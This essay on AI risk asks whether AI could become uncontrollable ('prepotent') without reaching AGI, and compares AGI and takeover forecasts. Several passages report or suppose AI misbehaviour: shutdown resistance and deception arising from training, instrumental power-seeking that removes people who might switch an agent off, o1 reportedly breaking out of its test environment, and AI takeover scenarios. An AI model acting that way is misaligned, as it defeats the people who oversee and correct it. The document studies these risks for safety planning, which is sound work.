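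A system does not need to resist human control if people cannot respond in time or have no means of stopping it. The final plunge in E-mini prices was over within seconds, so the trading programs had no human response to overcome. Kahn's doomsday machine does not need to resist its owners because its designers leave out any means of calling it off.

Competition and dependence work through human choices, while copying, speed and deliberate design do not depend on anyone's continued consent. If everyone agreed to stop, competitive pressure between human owners would disappear, and people would have to accept the losses from giving up systems they depend on. Competition could continue after such an agreement only if machines were competing without people, like the automated organisations in Critch's story that fortify their factories against one another.

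All five are cruder than planning. An agent can change its tactics when people try something new, but a worm with only one way of spreading fails once people block that route everywhere.

### What replaces general intelligence

The comparison with a virus suggests that a narrow AI system might need to beat only one human defence, but people usually have several.

Suppose a system must get past five defences and has an independent 50% chance of beating each. It will beat all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If it becomes certain to beat one, its overall chance rises only to about 6% (0.5⁴). A single narrow skill therefore adds little when the defences are independent.

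But human defences often share weaknesses. Patching computers, arresting an attacker and disconnecting a network all take time, so a fast enough system could defeat all three. Most defences also need electricity and people willing to work together. A narrow system is most dangerous when its one strength exploits a weakness that many defences share.

Narrow systems do worse in a long contest, because people learn and invent new defences. Conficker survived for more than eleven years, but mostly on computers whose owners were not trying hard to remove it. The longer a process must continue without human help, the more general its abilities need to be. A machine economy that had to keep running for decades against determined opposition, for example, would face exhausted mines, missing parts and new kinds of sabotage.

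### Which cases could survive unanimous opposition

Four hypothetical developments could continue even if everyone wanted to stop them: a doomsday machine that has fired, an economy that maintains and defends itself, software that builds and protects its own hardware, and an invention that spreads on its own. In each case, either the damage is already done or the process has its own supply of energy and materials.

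The other situations depend on coordination failure. Today's worms, feeds, trading programs and service networks run on equipment that people own and could switch off, even if stopping some of them would be expensive and a society more dependent on them might lose many lives by doing so.

Coordination failure can be as deadly as prepotence. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that humanity could die out despite being able to prevent its extinction at every point, but they mostly set this possibility aside. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives coordination failure a larger role, as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe. One kind is systemic risk, which arises from the way AI becomes part of society and does not require any single system to behave badly.

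The idea of an amplifier fits the automated economy well, because competition could lead people to give up control but could not by itself make machines disobey a unanimous order to stop.

### Why a goal might matter

A goal could explain why a machine would disobey such an order. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligent agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal for the future if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and controls more resources. It may also have reason to remove threats, including people who might switch it off.

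Even a modest goal could lead to this behaviour. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that there were really 32, if it didn't have to give up anything it valued to do so.

This argument explains why a machine might defy everyone at once and why it might prepare for countermeasures nobody had tried yet. Copying and competition explain neither. But the argument applies most clearly to a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, and Bostrom says competition between powerful agents complicates it in ways people do not fully understand.

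In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the argument, supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random. Rational choice is then biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that preserve the agent's existing desires, which supports part of Bostrom's list. However, this bias is much weaker than a reason to take over the world, and it does not show how often real systems would resist being switched off.

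### Carlsmith's case against the other routes

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, concentrates on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
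- Strategic awareness means that this model shows, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and raised this to more than 10% in 2022. These figures cover only catastrophes in which AI seeks power, not the total risk from AI.

Carlsmith considers other accidents less threatening because the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people containing it. An AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not try to keep it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. He accepts that computer viruses and pathogens are a closer comparison, but points out that they too lack the relevant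 intelligence and agency.

This argument seriously challenges the claim that prepotent AI needs no agent, and it applies to most of the six cases. People could remove Conficker, close a stock exchange or turn off a feed. The argument is less convincing when people have already given a system enormous power. Kahn's computer needs only the bomb connected to it, and a mature machine economy would already run the mines and factories. Noticing the problem also does little good if the damage takes minutes and the repair takes years.

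Carlsmith and Critch also disagree about where to direct effort. Critch emphasises the relations between many people and many AI systems, while Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably align a single system with its designers' intentions. Their disagreement resembles the one between Critch and Christiano over the Production Web.

Carlsmith's view of what a dangerous system must look like is closer to Critch and Krueger's than his emphasis on agents suggests. His standard for advanced capability does not require AGI, and the agent can consist of several programs. He imagines a company automating its chief executive's planning. One program proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides up the work. No single program pursues higher earnings, but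 the combined system plans to increase them.

Strategic awareness is harder to combine with narrow AI, because a system needs broad knowledge of people, institutions and machines to predict what would happen if people tried to turn it off. It might be superhuman only at hacking and still need this broad knowledge.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats generality as a larger part of the danger. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and considers the risk greatest when a system has all three. Systems that lack one are easier to manage, and those that lack two are easier still. He proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three, with lighter rules for systems that are demonstrably weak, narrow or passive.

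Aguirre compares narrow tools to a chainsaw, which can do great harm but is a different kind of danger from a pet tiger. He also warns that the three properties are hard to keep apart, because increasing one a lot tends to increase the others. If he is right, developers who try to build an extremely capable narrow system may end up with a broader or more autonomous one.

One of Aguirre's examples of the least troublesome AI is a program that bids in auctions. It is autonomous, but neither general nor especially capable. The programs in the 2010 crash were similar, and the crash came from how they interacted. A regulator who graded each program separately could approve all of them and miss the combined risk. Still, people contained the crash within minutes, which supports his view that such systems are manageable.

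He also thinks engineers could combine limited components into a general and capable system under strict human control, citing Drexler's services model as an example. This seems plausible if one team designs the whole system and people make the important decisions. It is much less plausible for a network that grows as companies connect their agents for profit, because nobody has designed the whole network.

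### Capable AI without agency

If agency is the main danger, developers could try to build capable AI without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. Its intended uses include helping researchers build more capable AI more safely.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit developing this idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says today's training methods can produce "implicit agency", or goal-seeking that nobody asked for. Language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers users approve of. This can encourage flattery and, in more capable systems, deception or resistance to shutdown.

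LawZero would train the Scientist AI only to estimate how likely statements are to be true. The system would learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it could study human writing without absorbing human aims. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers, a property called consequence invariance. For example, a forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to predict bank runs, since the prediction could start one. Under consequence invariance, it would get no reward for influencing depositors. Separate code would carry out any actions, and a guardrail would withhold answers that seemed too risky.

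*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives the formal argument. According to LawZero's summary, its main result is that, under stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and the training gives it no reason to do this. LawZero still has to test the assumptions by experiment.

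The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. These limits matter for prepotence because people could lose control of the economy even if the predictor had no hidden goal, for example if thousands of companies used its honest predictions to automate faster than their rivals. Removing agency from one system would therefore reduce an important danger without removing the others. Critics also argue that leading AI models are advancing so quickly that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, which introduces an April 2026 interview with him.

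### Do tools turn into agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argues that people will not be content with AI that only gives advice. Agents are worth more because human approval slows everything down and, by Amdahl's law, limits how much a firm can gain from faster software. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams of humans and computers, human judgement helped at first, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

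Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run should learn more efficiently than one that learns only from the data it is given. An agent can also choose not to act when acting would not help, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

Developers have since moved in this direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies are building agents because users want them. It also argues that training models to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

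People replying to Branwen tend to accept that people will build agents, but question how much freedom those agents need. A program can do more than give advice without being free to do whatever serves its goal. Choosing training examples is a kind of action, but it is far from pursuing goals in the outside world. Trading programs act without asking permission, but their owners can restrict them to a few types of action.

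Another reply is that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text and needs only a little extra training to become a useful assistant. The most capable part could then remain a tool. This reply fits early chatbots better than current models, which developers train extensively by reinforcement learning. It also partly supports Branwen's case, because if turning a tool into an agent takes little extra work, many people will be able to do it.

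Branwen's argument is mainly about what people are likely to build. It is a good reason to expect that the first prepotent system, if there ever is one, will include agents, but it does not show that prepotence requires them. There would probably be many agents. Critch and Krueger expect that once someone can use a powerful AI system effectively, others will want to share control of it, buy copies or build their own.

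One of Branwen's examples shows how much influence a tool can have without becoming an agent. A navigation app only suggests routes and leaves the driving to people, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse. A tool that advised millions of companies could similarly affect the whole economy, although people could stop that influence by ignoring the advice.

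### Narrow tools with dangerous products

Some tools are dangerous mainly because of what people could make with them. Biological design software, for instance, can be narrow and passive, but someone might use it to help create something that spreads and that nobody can recall.

Critch and Krueger exclude such "hazardous deliverables" from their research agenda, and note that people had already developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons without AI. Turchin and Denkenberger include them in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts risks by how powerful the AI is and by whose agency is involved. It has categories for harm from many interacting agents and from AI with no agency, and its narrow AI risks include help with dangerous biotechnology and other weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre generally favours lighter rules for narrow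 and passive systems, but makes an exception for AI with expert knowledge of virology.

Turchin and Denkenberger's approach is more useful for deciding which risks to prevent, but whether such a tool counts as prepotent AI is a separate question. Kahn's computer decides when to set off the bomb, while design software leaves people to decide whether to make and release what it designs. As long as people can refuse, it is clearer to call the software a tool that contributes to a catastrophe. The case for calling the whole system prepotent would be much stronger if an automated laboratory designed, made and released the product itself.

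The software's contribution also depends on how soon people could have made the same product without it. The AI contributed little if they would have made it a month later, and much more if nobody could have made it for decades.

Excluding these tools from the definition does not make them any safer, so precautions still have to apply to access, manufacture and release.

### How general-purpose models change the odds

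In 2021, Carlsmith gave a reason to doubt that specialised AI would become dangerous long before anyone built a broadly capable system, though that had been easy to imagine a year earlier. Many useful tasks lack large sets of training data, so the cheapest way to automate them might be to build a general system that can learn each new task from a few examples.

Developers have largely followed that path. As Aguirre explains, predicting text well requires so many abilities that a model trained only to do this becomes surprisingly general. General-purpose models ran the 2026 worms, changed people's minds in the persuasion experiments and wrote the code in the tests of automated research. A developer who wants a superhuman hacker or persuader may now have little reason to start with a narrow system.

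This makes it less likely that a narrow system will become prepotent first, but it does not make narrow systems less dangerous. Suppose that the narrow route has a constant risk of *a* per year and the general-purpose route a constant risk of *b*. The chance that the narrow route comes first, if either does, is

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

If both risks are 1% a year, the chance is 50%. If progress in general-purpose AI raises *b* to 5% while the yearly risk from narrow AI stays at 1%, the chance falls to about 17%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either risk.

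General-purpose models could increase the risk from narrow AI, because they can write specialised software and companies already use large models to train smaller, cheaper ones for particular jobs. Narrow systems can also need very little computing power. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. His proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations is roughly five million times what AlphaFold used, so such a limit would not restrict similar tools.

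"Narrow" and "short of AGI" now describe very different systems. A model that can write software, argue about politics and break into computers is not narrow, but it may still be poor at choosing a research problem or running a factory. A specialised system seems less likely to become prepotent by itself than it did in 2020. The main exception is a simple trigger for an enormous weapon, and that risk depends more on military decisions than on progress in AI.

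It now seems more likely than it did in 2020 that general-purpose systems could become prepotent before they reach AGI. They already have some of the relevant skills, and people are connecting them to real businesses and equipment. But to hold out for years against a united humanity, they would also need to keep their hardware running and solve problems that nobody had prepared them for. A group of systems that could do all this would lack few of an AGI's abilities.

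## Which date AI risk forecasts should track

If a general-purpose system could become prepotent before it reached AGI, people who plan around the arrival of AGI might act too late. Much planning still starts from the median AGI forecast, the date by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. But several of the best-known forecasts of late 2026 give dates for something other than AGI.

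### What forecasters are dating

Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "timelines" can mean at least six things: the time until an AI system has some particular ability, until AI has some effect on the physical world, until the point of no return, until humans drop out of AI research, until AI has visibly taken over, or until everyone is dead. Two forecasters who agree on all six dates could still seem to disagree by years if they use the word for different ones.

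The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, gives separate dates for several abilities:

- An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
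- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means when it uses the term AGI.

These forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would exist before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They also gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

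The main reason for the change was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the findings. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that a combined score on many tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

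Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI progress would be roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the probability of this speedup below 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates fall in a fairly narrow range, but several of the methods rely on data from one company.

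Other forecasts give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) came out in February, before the Anthropic investigation. In early September, the median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus was February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
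| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | Automation of 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | Median of February 2033 |

Only the TED-AI and Metaculus forecasts are about AGI. The others are about coding or AI research, and a system could reach those milestones while remaining poor at much else. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think progress in other fields will depend on things a fast AI researcher cannot easily supply, such as data from those fields. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat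 below 50%.

The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They are useful estimates of how fast developers could go, but they cannot show when people would lose the ability to slow down.

Surveys can cover AI's impact separately from its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. Respondents were asked about AI's overall impact on society as well as the date of AGI, so they could predict that AGI would arrive soon but that little would change afterwards.

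### Christiano on takeover within three years

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano had disputed the ending of Critch's Production Web five years earlier, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including President Trump, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

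This is much closer to prepotence than an AGI forecast is, because it concerns what people could stop. But Christiano's definition requires systems that pursue goals, so it leaves out Kahn's doomsday machine. It also seems to require less for a system to count as unstoppable. One person cannot stop the US military, but it would stop if all its soldiers and commanders agreed to. Similarly, AI systems that relied on human supporters could take over in Christiano's sense before they met the unanimity condition.

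Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the risk over three years near 50% if AI laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

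These are personal judgements that rest on different conditions, so they are hard to compare exactly. Still, Christiano seems to consider the ability to overthrow a government about three times as likely within a year as an actual takeover. A forecast of what AI can do is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of when people lose control, even when the same person makes both.

### Planning for the earliest plausible date

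Alexey Turchin (2019), in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, argues that planners should look for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI rather than the median date. Planning around the median would be like scheduling a bridge's repairs for the date by which it had a 50% chance of collapsing. If safety research is ready only by then, there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI will arrive first.

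Turchin also forecasts a different event, the arrival of "dangerous AI", which he defines as AI powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, whether or not it is AGI. This includes systems that can act independently in the world, systems that start improving themselves, and narrow systems that help people do dangerous research in fields such as biotechnology. The last group includes the "hazardous deliverables" that Critch and Krueger set aside.

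He proposes acting once the cumulative probability of dangerous AI within a given period reaches 5%. In an expert poll he cites, the probability of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, so it would reach 5% after four years. The median estimate in such polls was decades away.

In a revised version, *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), Turchin used a 10% threshold and concluded that the probability of dangerous AI would reach it before 2030. He stressed that this was the early part of a probability distribution, not a prediction, and acknowledged that some of the earliest forecasts, for 2021 and 2022, had been wrong. A failed forecast proves little, because an event with a 5% probability usually doesn't happen, but this also makes it hard to tell whether the 5% estimate was well founded.

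The date could also come earlier because, according to the paper, causing a catastrophe becomes easier as the available tools improve. Better equipment for reading and making DNA, for example, would leave an AI system with less to work out for itself. A model that was safe to release in one year might therefore be dangerous a few years later without getting any better. AGI forecasts do not account for this because they compare machines with people and ignore what other tools are available.

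The comparison with a bridge has limits. Engineers have seen many bridges fail, so they can estimate from experience how likely an early failure is. Forecasters have no such record for dangerous AI, and their estimates of unlikely early dates are probably less reliable than their medians. Closing a bridge too soon also does relatively little harm, whereas Turchin himself warns that rushed attempts to ban AI would probably fail and could damage longer-term work on alignment. Publishing early dates is also risky. Reviewers of the 2019 paper advised him to remove specific ones in case they encouraged governments to race for AI.

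In late 2026, the 5% threshold hardly helps people choose between forecasts. A 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is far above it. Even the Metaculus median of February 2033 would imply a 5% chance within about six months if the yearly probability were constant, although it probably starts lower and rises. Someone who accepts Turchin's threshold should therefore already be taking precautions, whichever forecast they prefer. The threshold is better suited to deciding when to begin preparations that take little effort, such as planning how to shut systems down, than to justifying the most disruptive measures.

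### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that planners should care about the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. This could come years before AGI is in use or the economy starts growing explosively, so planners who prepare for those events may act too late.

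He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AGI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and are beginning to speed up growth. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power.
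- Persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI developers will not take the risk seriously, although AI is not very capable at anything except persuasion.

Only the first example involves AGI, and even there people lose their chance before anyone releases it. The other two resemble the automated economy and the persuasion tools, which people could still switch off if they all agreed. The point of no return can therefore come before prepotence, because it depends on actual political opposition, which the unanimity condition leaves out.

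Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about existential risks in general. Ord thinks that when a disaster has delayed effects, as climate change does, people should focus on the time when they can still do something about it.

Some readers objected that there may be no day that marks the point of no return. One gave the example of a falling 1 kg ball, which gains about 10 units of momentum (kg·m/s) each second, ignoring air resistance. If the only net available can stop at most 50 units, the point of no return comes after five seconds. A net twice as strong would move that point to ten seconds. The point depends on the net as well as the ball, so nobody can use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

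The same reader argued that people lose influence over AI continuously, and that they lost some in 1960, when Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to work on alignment, and some when OpenAI was founded. Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point for a particular group and relative to its current influence, so influence lost in the past does not count. In his essay, he also allows that people might lose control over several years, or might already be losing it. Mowshowitz expects a gradual loss but thinks it is still useful to talk about a point.

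The objection is right about single dates, so a forecast should specify who would act and what they would do, because each action has its own deadline. In the earlier example of an economy that depends on machines, people needed two years to prepare for a safe shutdown. If the companies' facilities could defend themselves by January 2035, people would have to start preparing by January 2033. Anyone planning a treaty might need to start even earlier, while a company that could turn off its own software in an afternoon could wait until just before January 2035.

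### A worked example

A simple model shows how much difference it makes to include prepotence without AGI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI arrives at a constant rate of 10% a year, that some system becomes prepotent without AGI at a constant rate of 2% a year, and that neither event affects the other.

The chance that prepotence without AGI comes first is its share of the total rate:

0.02 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.02 / 0.12 ≈ 17%.

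For an event with a constant rate *r*, the median wait is ln 2 / *r*. That gives 6.9 years for AGI alone and 5.8 years for whichever event comes first. Someone who planned only for AGI would use a median about fourteen months too late.

This compares prepotence with the arrival of AGI, but a new AGI might be easy to turn off. Suppose that AGI takes another five years to become prepotent. The AGI route then produces the first prepotent system only if two things happen. AGI must arrive before prepotence without AGI, which has a probability of 0.10/0.12, or about 83%. The other route must also produce nothing for the next five years, which has a probability of e^(−0.02 × 5), or about 90%. The chance that the route without AGI wins is therefore

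1 − 0.83 × 0.90 ≈ 25%.

| Yearly rate of prepotence without AGI | Delay between AGI and its becoming prepotent | Chance that the first prepotent system is not AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 17% |
| 2% | Five years | 25% |
| 0.5% | None | 5% |
| 0.5% | Five years | 7% |

With the five-year delay and the 2% rate, the median wait for prepotence by either route is 9.9 years. The AGI median of 6.9 years is then three years too early as a forecast of prepotence, although there is a 17% chance that a system becomes prepotent before AGI exists. People who rely on the AGI median may therefore expect a loss of control too soon in most cases and have no warning in the rest.

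The answer depends heavily on the smaller rate. At 2% a year, a planner who ignored prepotence without AGI would leave out one case in six, which is hard to justify. At 0.5%, leaving it out might be a reasonable simplification. No AI system has become prepotent, so nobody has data to distinguish between these rates.

### When both routes have the same causes

The two routes are unlikely to be independent. Better chips, more investment and better algorithms would speed up most of them.

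Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. The annual rates are 18% for AGI and 3.6% for prepotence without AGI if progress is fast, and 2% and 0.4% if it is slow. The average rates are still 10% and 2%. The rate for AGI is five times the other rate in both cases, so the chance that prepotence without AGI comes first is still 17%. But the median wait rises to 9.7 years for AGI and 8.1 years for whichever comes first.

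News about AGI would now also be evidence about the other route. If five years passed without either event, the chance that progress is fast would fall from 50% to about 28%, and both dangers would seem further off. The AGI date is a better guide here than it would be if the routes were independent.

A shared cause could also produce prepotence and AGI at once. If half of the 2% comes from breakthroughs that create AGI at the same moment, the total rate falls to 11%, and the chance that prepotence comes strictly before AGI falls to 0.01/0.11, or about 9%.

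Other causes could affect the two routes differently. Rules that restricted only the largest models might halve the AGI rate to 5% and leave the rate for prepotence without AGI at 2%. The median wait for the first event would rise from 5.8 to 9.9 years, but the share of cases in which prepotence comes before AGI would also rise, to 29%. A government that adopted such rules would therefore have less reason to treat AGI as the main warning sign.

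Constant rates are probably unrealistic. If Christiano's 10% for the first year and 50% for three years described the same conditions, the yearly risk would have to average about 25% in the second and third years. When the risk rises this quickly, which route comes first depends on how the two rates change, and a small error in either rate could reverse the order.

### Reasons to keep the AGI date

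The AGI date has practical advantages. Many people track it, so surveys and forecasting platforms have a record of how estimates change, while no comparable record exists for prepotence. A government can compare the methods of these sources and see which were too optimistic.

Progress towards AGI would also strengthen most of the routes, since many of the systems involved are general-purpose models. Turchin accepts much of this. He thinks most kinds of dangerous AI cluster around human-level ability, and suggests using the share of human work AI can do to measure how far away they are. The clearest exceptions are automated weapons such as the doomsday machine.

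The alternative dates are harder to observe. People might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, and they could not test whether a system is prepotent by waiting to see whether they could stop it. Even a date that forecasters estimate badly may be more useful than one they cannot estimate at all.

AGI is also hard to observe, which weakens this defence. Definitions differ, and a patchwork AGI might have no clear date of arrival. The correlation with other routes is a good reason to keep following progress in AI, but it doesn't justify using the median as a deadline. Lifland and colleagues don't use it as one, and the date they treat as urgent comes before AGI. They want companies to pause or slow down before building a Superhuman AI Researcher, partly because they think companies are not on track to align one.

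### What forecasters could measure instead

The AI Futures Project already uses time horizon, coding uplift and revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. In August 2026, all three indicators gave similar dates.

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with about a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR uses a fixed set of tasks, so the results are easy to compare. But nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. METR points out that one assumption about how the trend accelerates can move the AI Futures Project's forecast date from 2028 to 2049.

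The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and two or three times shorter for typical work inside AI companies. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 200 hours of easily checked software work but only three to five hours of typical work inside an AI company.

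Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up human programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

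The weak point of the calculation is its starting value. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in early 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who relied on AI were less likely to take part. If the true figure in August had been 1.1, the same calculation would give 38 months instead of 21. A reader also asked why uplift should show that human programmers are no longer needed at all, since a tool can make people much faster and still be useless without them.

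Revenue is easier to count but is a less direct measure of what AI can do. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that sales can rise because customers are running trials or because suppliers are helping to finance the purchases. Competition could also hold revenue down while AI keeps improving.

All three indicators concern coding, so they reveal little about self-sufficient factories or automated weapons. The six cases suggest others.

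| Case | What to measure | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying software | Copying and removal rates on well-defended networks | Hidden copies, and whether the software could do large-scale physical damage |
| Persuasion tools | Changes in opinion that last for months across a whole platform | Private advice to officials, and control that people hand over to save money |
| Automated economy | The share of essential goods that people could still produce without AI | Whether the machines would obey a shutdown order |
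| Fast interacting machines | How long people have to cancel an automated decision | Secret systems, and officers who approve everything |
| Networks of AI services | The hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and single agents cannot | Private networks, and sudden gains from a better coordinator |
| Automated research | How much AI speeds up research, and how many experiments it runs without people | A dangerous invention made at ordinary speed |

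Researchers could obtain some of these figures. Guan and colleagues could run their worm again on a network with antivirus software and firewalls, which would give the first measured removal rate. Stock exchanges already record how quickly their trading pauses take effect. Armed forces are unlikely to publish how long an officer has to reject a computer's recommendation, although that figure may matter most.

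The indicators would also give very different amounts of warning. The share of goods that people can produce without AI would probably take years to change. A better coordinator could make a network of agents far more capable in a week, and a dangerous invention might not appear in any statistics until someone used it.

Most of these measures describe machines. Governments could also measure what people can still do without them, by rehearsing a shutdown. For example, a regional grid operator could run the power supply for a day without its automated controls and record what failed and how long the staff took to fix it. If the staff needed more help each year, the region would be growing more dependent, regardless of how AGI forecasts had changed. The rehearsal would not show whether machines would resist a real shutdown, because the operator would be switching off systems that still responded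 to commands.
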